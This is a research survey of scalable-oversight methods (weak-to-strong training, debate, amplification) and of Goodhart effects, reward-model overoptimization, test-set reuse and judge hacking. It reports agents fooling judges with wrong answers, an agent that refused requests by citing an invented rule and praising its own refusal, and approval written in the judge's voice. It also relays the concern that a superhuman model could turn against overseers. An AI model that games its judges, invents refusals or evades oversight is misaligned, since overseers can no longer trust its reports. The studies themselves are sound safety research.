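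The main danger is that the student learns to predict what the teacher would say, including its mistakes. Suppose a teacher gives 100 statements yes-or-no labels and gets 70 right, and the student agrees with 67 of the correct labels and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The student gets 85 right, because it is also correct on the 18 statements where it disagrees with a wrong label. It agrees with the teacher on 79 statements, more than the teacher got right, so it must have copied some errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the teacher's accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

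Their remedy for language tasks was to change what the student trains towards. For each statement, let *w* be the teacher's probability that it is true, and let *s* be 1 if the student currently leans towards true and 0 if it leans towards false. The new target is:

(1 − α)*w* + α*s*

With α = 0.5, if the teacher gives a statement a 0.3 chance of being true but the student believes it, the target is 0.65, so the student can keep its own view when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student usually being right when the two disagree, because it also reinforces the student's confident errors.

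*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for models that predict numbers. Under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so the guaranteed gain is zero for a student that copies the teacher perfectly. The paper also warns against training the student for too long.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Chen and colleagues report that simply filtering out labels that look wrong can leave a poorer set of questions, after which the student does badly on hard ones. When they improved both the labels and the questions, PGR reached 100% for some models on mathematics.

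EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Most attempts to increase it failed, including training a new copy of the student on labels from the trained one. Rewarding confidence did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain wasn't significant (*p* = 0.135). Sixteen or more wins would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time, so the method may help slightly on most datasets and do more harm on a few. The basic effect seems reliable, at least on language tasks, but the gains from modifying the method seem to depend on the models and the data.

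Both experiments may make weak supervision look better than it would be with a superhuman student, because the models' training text contains human answers to many similar questions. A student that has read thousands of pages of school science only needs a hint about which answers to give, and there may be no such pages about things no human knows. To test whether the effect depends on this earlier exposure, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a stronger model that had learned from images without any labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. This shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen human labels in training, but not how much the human answers in the training text contribute to the results on language.

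A second difference is that the students had no special practice in imitating small models, whereas a future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may find human mistakes easy to predict. Larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less, but that trend could reverse if the teacher is a person whose mistakes the model can easily predict.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike calls it a "leap of faith" to rely on weak-to-strong generalization where nobody can check the result. He adds that a superhuman model could probably detect when its overseers were taking that leap, and that this would be a natural moment for it to turn against them. EleutherAI likewise concludes that someone has to verify the student model's behaviour with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

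### Experiments that cross the families

Very few experiments have put two of these families on one scale. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest to the common design in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. They turned SciQ, a set of science exam questions, into proposed answers to mark right or wrong. The weak model was a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, and the strong one had 7 billion. In one condition the strong model wrote background information on each question for the weak model to read. In another, two copies of the strong model argued for and against the proposed answer.

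| How the weak model made its labels | Weak model's accuracy | Trained student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| With background information | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| With background information, combining 11 runs | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| After one round of debate | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| After three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background information raised the weak model's accuracy by 7.3 points, but raised the student's by only 2.2. Without it, the weak model was wrong on 32.4% of answers and the student trained on its labels was wrong on 17.4%, so the background information probably removed some labelling errors that the student would not have reproduced anyway. Comparing protocols by label accuracy can therefore exaggerate the differences between them.

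Debate did slightly worse than no help, but this was a poor test because the debaters had not been trained to follow instructions and the judge was a very small model. The judge correctly said no when asked directly whether organic chemistry is the study of the chemistry of hydrogen, but said yes after reading a debate in which one side called hydrogen the most abundant element in living organisms. Sang and colleagues suggest that debate may not suit questions with objective answers. The gains on code and grid puzzles in Elasky's experiments make that unlikely. A better explanation is that the judge could not assess the arguments.

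In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained the weak model on correct labels, with the strong model's debates as context, so that it could learn which arguments to trust before having it label data for the strong model. This improved results on the language tasks from the original weak-to-strong paper. Using several weak models together also helped with long arguments. The contrast with Sang's result suggests that a weak judge may need training to benefit from debate, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

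The 2026 project by Wen and colleagues included critique among the methods it tested. Before Anthropic's automated researchers began their search, two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Three were training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, and drawing labels from the strong model with no supervision. The fourth used reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that helped the weak one. The tests covered chat preferences, mathematics and code, with one set of questions similar to those in training and one set that differed. Most methods had a PGR of about 0.2, and the best result on chat preferences was 0.23. It is therefore practical to measure critique and weak labels on the same scale, even with small models.

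None of these three experiments included amplification. A research note from November 2026 also compares debate, decomposition and a judge working alone. For now, researchers choose between the families largely on theoretical grounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites debate's theoretical properties as the reason for being more hopeful about it than about controlling how a model generalises.

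The families can also be combined. Leike suggests collecting human judgements on some debates and training a strong model to extend those judgements to new debates. He also suggests splitting a task until it can't be split further, then supervising the pieces with a model trained on weak labels. A fair comparison of the separate protocols would show which of these combinations to test first.

### A plan for a three-way comparison

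The following plan uses two sets of questions, because amplification should do well on tasks that divide easily. In the first set, each claim about a company depends on figures from several tables in its accounts. In the second, the overseer must judge whether an assistant deceived a user in a long conversation, and the experimenter knows the truth from the assistant's instructions. The results for the two sets stay separate, since an average could hide opposite rankings of the protocols.

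Each set has 8,000 unlabelled questions for training and 5,000 for the hidden test. All have proposed answers, half of which are right. Another 1,000 questions with correct answers let the weak model practise its role under each protocol. The experimenter uses only these 1,000 to write instructions for splitting questions, and spends the same number of hours writing instructions for each protocol. Otherwise, human insight could enter amplification without being counted, as it did in 2018.

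The overseer's effort is the number of tokens the weak model reads and writes. The amounts below are illustrative, and a pilot would provide real ones.

| Protocol | What the weak model does | Tokens per question | Questions labelled with 4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Marks the proposed answer alone | 500 | 8,000 |
| Amplification | Splits the question, reads the strong model's answers to the parts and marks the proposed answer | 1,000 | 4,000 |
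| Debate | Reads a debate between two copies of the strong model and marks the proposed answer | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The experimenter runs the comparison twice. In the first run, every protocol labels the same 2,000 questions, which isolates the quality of the labels. In the second, every protocol gets 4 million tokens of the overseer's effort. Debate could win the first run and lose the second if another protocol uses fewer tokens per label and its 8,000 labels train the student better than debate's 2,000 higher-quality ones. Extra labels won't help much if the weak model makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind.

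A human overseer's effort would be measured in minutes, including time spent on practice and rejected attempts. A model that imitates the overseer, like the one Christiano and colleagues used, counts as computation, not effort. Debate can also use a model that predicts the judge's verdicts, so the experimenter should allow such imitators under every protocol or under none. The report should also state the strong model's computation separately, because debate and amplification use it to produce labels, but weak-to-strong supervision doesn't.

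Three controls help to interpret the scores. The strong model answers the test questions without any training, which shows how well it performs with only a simple prompt. Another copy trains only on the 1,000 correct answers, and if a protocol can't beat it, the overseer's work didn't improve the score. A third copy trains on correct labels for the same questions as each protocol, and its score is the ceiling. No one uses the hidden test to choose prompts or decide when to stop training.

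Each protocol needs ten complete runs, with new labels and new training each time, because chance affects both. If the final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and two protocols' students differ on 10% of test questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.63 points. With Holm's correction for the three pairwise comparisons, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two points even at the strictest threshold, which is just enough to detect a gain as large as the one Sang and colleagues found with background information.

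One round of labelling doesn't test the iterated part of amplification. In a second round, the trained student from each protocol replaces the strong model, answering the subquestions in amplification and arguing both sides in debate. Under weak-to-strong supervision, the student teaches a new copy. The original weak model still splits questions and judges debates, and its effort in both rounds counts towards the total.

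## Why a measure gets worse when it is optimised

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in Britain, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In oversight, a judge's approval or a protocol's accuracy on 500 questions can be good evidence of quality until someone starts selecting for that measure.

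### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal.

In the **regressional** kind, the measure contains error, so choosing the highest score favours items whose scores the error has raised. If a judge rates twenty proofs and a researcher keeps the top one, that proof is probably good, but the judge probably also overrated it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact.

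In the **extremal** kind, selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Among ordinary arguments, the more detailed ones may usually be sounder, so a judge learns to trust detail. But the most detailed of 10,000 arguments may be detailed only because it is padded. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional kind to interpolation and the extremal kind to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

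In the **causal** kind, someone intervenes to change the measure without changing the goal, whereas the first two kinds need only selection. Suppose debaters with the right answer tend to quote more, because the text supports them. A researcher who notices this might instruct every debater to quote more. The judge's approval may rise, but the answers stay the same.

In the **adversarial** kind, an agent with a different goal exploits the measure. If an agent wants approval and knows that the judge tries divisors only up to 20, it can list 899 as a prime. Incentives can create such agents. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. Similarly, a critic rewarded for every flaw the judge accepts has a reason to invent flaws.

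The kinds can overlap. Training can push an agent towards answers like 899 even if the agent knows nothing about the judge, which is closer to the extremal kind. The failure becomes adversarial if the agent works out where the judge is weak and exploits those weaknesses.

### The simplest case

Suppose a judge's score *S* is the sum of an answer's true quality *Q* and an error *E*. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and they are independent. Let σ² be the variance of quality and τ² the variance of the error. The score then has variance σ² + τ², and its covariance with quality is σ², since the error is unrelated to quality. For normal variables, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is the score times the covariance divided by the variance:

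E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose we draw 20 answers and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and error have equal variance, the standard deviation of the score is √2 times that of quality, so the winning score is on average 1.87 × √2 = 2.64 standard deviations of quality above the mean. By the formula, the winning answer's quality is on average only half that far above the mean, and error accounts for the other half.

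| Error variance, relative to quality | Gain in score from best-of-20 | Real gain in quality | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 1.87 | All |
| Equal | 2.64 | 1.32 | A half |
| Four times as large | 4.18 | 0.84 | A fifth |

The worst judge in the table reports the largest gain. A steep rise in approval may therefore be a sign of a noisy judge.

The share of the score gain that reflects real quality doesn't depend on the number of answers. With equal variances, best-of-1,000 raises the score by 4.58 and quality by 2.29. Under these assumptions, selecting from more answers widens the gap between score and quality but always raises quality too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula and point out this consequence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If quality falls while the score rises, the fall must have a cause other than independent normal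 error.

### Errors with heavy tails

Whether a very high score indicates high quality can depend on the shape of the error distribution. If quality and error are both standard normal and an answer scores 10, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times more likely than a quality of 0 with an error of 10, so a very high score indicates high quality. A heavy-tailed error is one whose chance of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is still normal, an extremely high score most likely comes from an extremely large error on an answer of ordinary quality.

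A simple example shows how this can make further optimisation reduce quality. A judge scores quality perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 to its score. The phrase seldom appears in 20 answers, and best-of-20 improves quality by 1.83 standard deviations on average. Best-of-100 improves it by 2.27. With best-of-1,000, the phrase appears 63% of the time, and the average improvement falls to 1.37. If there were only one such phrase, quality would eventually recover, because a large enough sample would contain many answers with the phrase, some of them good. But a heavy-tailed error has no largest bonus, so larger samples keep turning up rarer phrases that add more to the score.

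*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for the case where the error in a score is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, then as the required score rises, the expected quality of the answers that reach it falls back to the average of all answers, because the selection acts on error rather than quality. If the error's tail is light enough, expected quality instead rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines whether further optimisation is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form).

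Optimising against a judge's scores can fail even if the judge's errors average zero. Kwa and colleagues imagine a judge that makes large errors on answers within one standard deviation of average quality and none on the rest. Very high scores then go almost entirely to these ordinary answers. They say the gain in quality from selecting for ever higher scores tends to zero, but it should tend to one standard deviation, because the better ordinary answers reach a high score more easily. Either way, assessing excellent work accurately doesn't help if the judge sometimes rates ordinary work higher.

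### Measuring how far an agent has moved

Researchers usually compare amounts of optimisation by measuring how far the agent's behaviour has moved from where it started. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide each answer's probability under the optimised agent by its probability under the original agent, take the logarithm, and average over the optimised agent's answers. The result is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

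For best-of-*n* there is a simple formula. Let *u* be the share of possible answers that score below a given answer. Keeping the best of *n* makes that answer *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely as before. The logarithm of this is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*, and for the winning answer log *u* averages −1/*n*, so:

KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With natural logarithms, this gives 2.05 for *n* = 20, 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 for *n* = 60,000. Even a large search stays fairly close to the original agent by this measure.

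*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound. If an agent answers yes or no with equal probability, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any number of samples. The formula is close to the true divergence when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice, as with long arguments, but not when answers are short.

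Developers often penalise an agent during training for diverging from its starting point, hoping to limit how much it can exploit the judge. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. The agent can behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce an answer that the judge hugely overrates. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high with a divergence close to zero, although its answers are no better than before.

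### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation continues, using reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences to serve as fallible judges. They then optimised GPT-3 models against these judges and used the gold model to score the results.

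One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small judge rated "a sponge" the best of ten answers. Its best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the gold model rated well below the sponge. Its best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge, so the gold model's ratings are evidently not always right either.

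Averaged over many questions, the gold scores followed smooth curves. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, then:

Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting agent. The coefficient α controls the initial improvement, and β controls how strongly further optimisation counteracts it. Each method has its own α and β, which can vary with the judge's size and training data. The curve for reinforcement learning probably doesn't hold close to *d* = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

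The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at *d* = 2 with a gain of 1, which corresponds to a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. Losing all of the gain, at *d* = 4, would take about 24 million samples. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>.

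The evidence for the best-of-*n* curve is unusually good, because Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to *n* = 60,000. They attribute the amount by which α falls short of the gain in the judge's score to regressional error, and the β term mainly to extremal error. Larger judges had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. The true performance of agents with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger agent did not over-optimise the judge sooner. That would be encouraging for oversight if it held generally, but it comes from only two sizes of agent.

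Reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. Divergence also includes any changes in the agent that are unrelated to the score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare the two methods. When they plotted the gold score against the judge's score instead, the methods looked much more alike.

The curves also suggest how much a developer would gain by retraining the judge during optimisation. If the agent covers a distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a newly retrained judge at each stage, and the coefficients stay the same, reinforcement learning gains an extra β*d* log *k*. This gain comes entirely from the β term, and regressional error remains. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

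### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears in methods that train an agent directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in *d*, like the best-of-*n* curve, fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

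The cause of the fall in quality is less clear. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. When they searched for strings that one of the models would overrate, the best they found was barely worth exploiting. Light-tailed, independent errors should not make quality fall, so they suspect that the errors in Gao's experiments depended on quality. The features that a judge overrates may be ones that make an answer worse. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

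Gao and colleagues found that more training data made a judge more robust, but they found no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a judge has learned from *M* comparisons and the agent may move by a divergence of at most *K*, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*). The derivation assumes that the answers are independent normal draws. A small *K* keeps the agent from concentrating on the rarest, best answers, and a small *M* keeps the judge from identifying them. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation no longer increases the attainable gain.

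Adding data therefore helps slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, doubling it would mean raising *M* to the fourth power, from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The formula explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, depending on the judge's size, the noise in the comparisons and the optimisation method. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted far worse. Growth in proportion to log *M* fitted almost as well, and with the smallest judge it couldn't be distinguished from growth in proportion to √log *M*.

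None of these curves holds for every judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, describes training runs in which the model exploited a judge's errors from the start, without first detectably improving its answers. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects from the models they used, but warned that their curves might not hold for agents able to manipulate the judge deliberately, which is a greater concern with the agents of 2026.

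### Reusing a test set

A researcher who tries many versions of a protocol on the same questions is also selecting on a score that is noisy because the number of questions is finite. Suppose 1,000 versions guess independently on 500 yes-or-no questions. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and the standard error of its score is √(0.25/500), or 2.24 points. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version should score about 57.2%. If the floor is 50% and the ceiling 60%, that is a PGR of 0.7 for random guessing.

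Real entries differ in quality, so the earlier formula applies. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, the variance of quality is 1 and the error variance is 5. The winner will look 7.9 points better than average, but only a sixth of that, 1.3 points, is real. With 5,000 questions, the error variance falls to 0.5. The winner will then look only 4.0 points better than average, but 2.6 of those points are real.

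The inflation is much worse if the researcher uses earlier scores to design later entries. If the researcher takes the same 1,000 guessing entries, reverses the answers of each one that scored below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote, the combined entry will score about 87% on the 500 test questions and 50% on any others. This happens because each entry now agrees with the answer key slightly more often than not, and the vote adds up these slight agreements. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the possible error for *k* entries and *n* questions as roughly √(log *k* / *n*) when the researcher fixes all entries in advance, and up to √(*k* / *n*) when each can depend on earlier results.

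Actual benchmarks have held up better than this. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and the paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public and final rankings of over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

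Part of the reason is that entries tend to resemble one another. When entries succeed and fail on the same questions, luck raises or lowers their scores together, so it doesn't help any one of them win. If the correlation between entries is *r*, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). Mania and colleagues studied 66 image classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This is a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the inflation in the first example from 7.2 points to 4.6.

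This record shouldn't reassure us too much about oversight benchmarks, which can be far smaller. The ImageNet test set in Mania's study had 50,000 images. By the standard calculation, a set that size can be used to score about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, before the risk of any score being off by more than a point exceeds 5%. A set of 120 grid puzzles gives much less protection against such errors.

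**Limited feedback** slows the inflation because the researcher learns less from each entry. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A researcher who submits random guesses then seldom learns which of them did slightly better than chance, so the majority-vote trick fails. The error in the best published score is at most of the order of (log *k* / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, however the researcher chooses entries. With *k* = 1,000 entries and *n* = 500 questions, this expression is 0.24, so the guarantee is weak for a small benchmark, though the method may do better in practice. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) applies a similar idea to data analysis in general. The analyst works freely on the training data, and an algorithm uses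 the reserved data only to check whether results from the training data also hold there.

A fresh test set removes the inflation caused by selection. The researcher selects on one set and reports the score on another, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over to new ones. This works fully only once, since selecting again on the new set would inflate its scores too. It also doesn't correct a fault that both sets share, such as a judge that always accepts 899 as prime.

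### Overfitting, gaming, contamination and saturation

These four problems can all make a benchmark score misleading, but they have different causes:

- **Overfitting** is a fit to the accidents of particular test questions, which Gao and colleagues treat as a special case of Goodhart's law.
- **Gaming** raises the score by a route that the benchmark was not meant to reward, as when one of Anthropic's automated researchers skipped the weak teacher.
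- **Contamination** means that a model met the test questions or their answers in training.
- **Saturation** leaves no room for a better method to show its advantage, as with the handwritten digits of MNIST, on which, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), current methods reach about 99.87%.

Testing models on new questions of the same kind reveals overfitting, and also contamination if the questions were unpublished when the models' training ended. It doesn't reveal gaming, because a shortcut that works on the old questions usually works on the new ones. New questions solve saturation only if they are harder.

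## Training a model against the judge, with and without an opponent

Training replaces an agent's answers with ones the judge approves, so a judge or protocol that ranked first before training may not rank first afterwards. Experimenters can test this by training an agent against the judge and then scoring its answers with an answer key that neither the agent nor the judge had access to.

### One agent and one judge

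Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls this kind of check a hidden-anchor audit. The anchor is the correct final answer, which never appears in a prompt or a reward. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K training question and judged them without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou audited the results on 1,319 other problems.

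| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

Rewarding the judge's approval caused the gap between approval and accuracy to grow. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the gap didn't grow and accuracy rose by three points.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and making it answer in a terse format. With normal reasoning, the model was right on 84% of similar problems, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was 9 points instead of 74. Approval can't exceed 100%, so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. The 74-point gap shows how badly an agent that is usually wrong can fool a judge, and isn't a forecast for a capable model on easy problems. But an agent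 working on problems at the limit of its ability will often be wrong, so the gap could be large there too.

Adding judges from other model families didn't solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B, which wasn't used in the training, accepted 48% of the agent's wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. A rule that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to approve let through 55% of wrong answers, up from 44%. When Zhou used this rule as the reward, the trained agent got 73% of its wrong answers past all three judges. A larger Qwen judge that Zhou had kept out of the training then accepted 85% of the agent's wrong answers, up from 56%.

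As the judge, Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer, but just 1% when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the agent's. Zhou also trained an agent against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the agent didn't become more accurate.

This remedy is weakest when the judge is much less able than the agent, which is the case scalable oversight is supposed to handle. In the training experiment, the judge could solve 93% of the problems alone, so it hardly needed the agent. On programming problems, Zhou picked the judge's favourite of 16 answers instead of training. Writing a solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge there, but slightly hurt a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

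Results can also differ between runs of the same experiment. When Gemma-3-12B served as both agent and judge, three of five runs showed judge hacking, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

### When the better judge is also fooled

Many tasks have no answer key, and the usual substitute is a stronger model's rating. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b score replies to a wide range of user requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, some immediately and others after reasoning, and used them as judges to train agents. Then gpt-oss-120b, which they call the gold-standard judge, scored the trained agents.

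The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard before any agent trained against that judge. Scores are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement beforehand | Gold-standard score of the trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with a scoring guide for each request | 89.7 | Low by the end |
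| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning developed through reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard's own reasoning | 85.9 | High by the end |

A developer who ranked judges by agreement would have put the Qwen3-4B judge last, but training against it produced the agents that scored highest under the gold standard. Larger judges without reasoning delayed judge hacking but didn't prevent it.

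The high scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 replies from a Llama-3.1-8B agent trained against the Qwen3-4B judge. The agent consistently refused the user's request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added text praising the refusal. The gold-standard judge kept rewarding this even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. The agent also did well on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares replies. It beat the benchmark's baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

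So the ranking before training was wrong, and the ranking afterwards rewarded deception. For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest substituting the verdicts of a more powerful judge that was not used in training. Liu and colleagues show that this can fail, because an agent trained against a small judge can learn tricks that also work on a large one. In this case, reading a few dozen replies would have revealed more than either judge's scores.

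### What sets the pace

A judge might fail quickly because it is weak, or because it is weak compared with the agent. Wang tried to separate these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 agents on GSM8K against eight judges, in 12 combinations. Wang measured how much of its original ability to reject wrong answers each judge lost. A judge that rejected 80% of wrong answers before the agent's training and 40% afterwards would have lost half.

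One comparison paired a 0.5-billion-parameter agent with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a 1.5-billion-parameter agent with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge lost half its ability to reject wrong answers after about 26 training steps, and the larger judge after about 90. Yet the smaller judge had the larger advantage over its agent, both in relative size and in Wang's measure of skill, so the gap between judge and agent does not explain why it degraded faster.

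Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to lose less of that ability (the rank correlation was −0.69). A benchmark of fixed judges is therefore of some use for predicting how much ability they will lose. But size predicts the loss poorly across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge lost 37% of its ability to reject wrong answers, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%.

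Even the best judge accepted some simple mistakes. In one problem, the 7-billion-parameter judge approved a solution in which the agent correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it solved about as many problems as the agent did, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the agent. Using an answer key as the reward raised the larger agent's accuracy by 5.4 points but made no detectable difference to the smaller one. The judges can therefore explain why the larger agent didn't improve when trained against them, but not why the smaller agent didn't.

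### Debate as the training reward

A fixed judge has the same blind spots throughout training. A critic that trains alongside the agent could help the judge by pointing out errors as the agent learns to make them.

In early experiments, researchers trained debaters to defend assigned answers to questions about QuALITY stories. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in 2024 that this kind of training made the judge more accurate. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the agent give its own answers and measured whether debate improved them.

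The agent was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The questions resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The agent's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 66%, and soon exceeded it.

Training worked as follows:

1. The agent, in the role of Alice, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
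2. The same model, in the role of Bob, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. Bob has a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and loses reward for exceeding it.
3. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes for Alice, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
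5. Training updates the model in both roles.

In the baseline, where Alice faced the judge without Bob, accuracy peaked and then fell while approval kept rising, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. With Bob, the correlation persisted for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

Debate raised peak accuracy by only about two points, to 74.7%. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. They consider it more important that debate kept its accuracy. This is reasonable, because without an answer key nobody would know when the baseline had reached its peak and training should stop.

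The transcripts suggest why the baseline failed. Alice increasingly wrote remarks approving the solution in the voice of the judge or an imaginary Bob. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice didn't develop these habits but still took shortcuts in the solutions. Bob often correctly pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the questions.

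Two simpler changes to the baseline made results worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up judge hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### Prompts that training overrides

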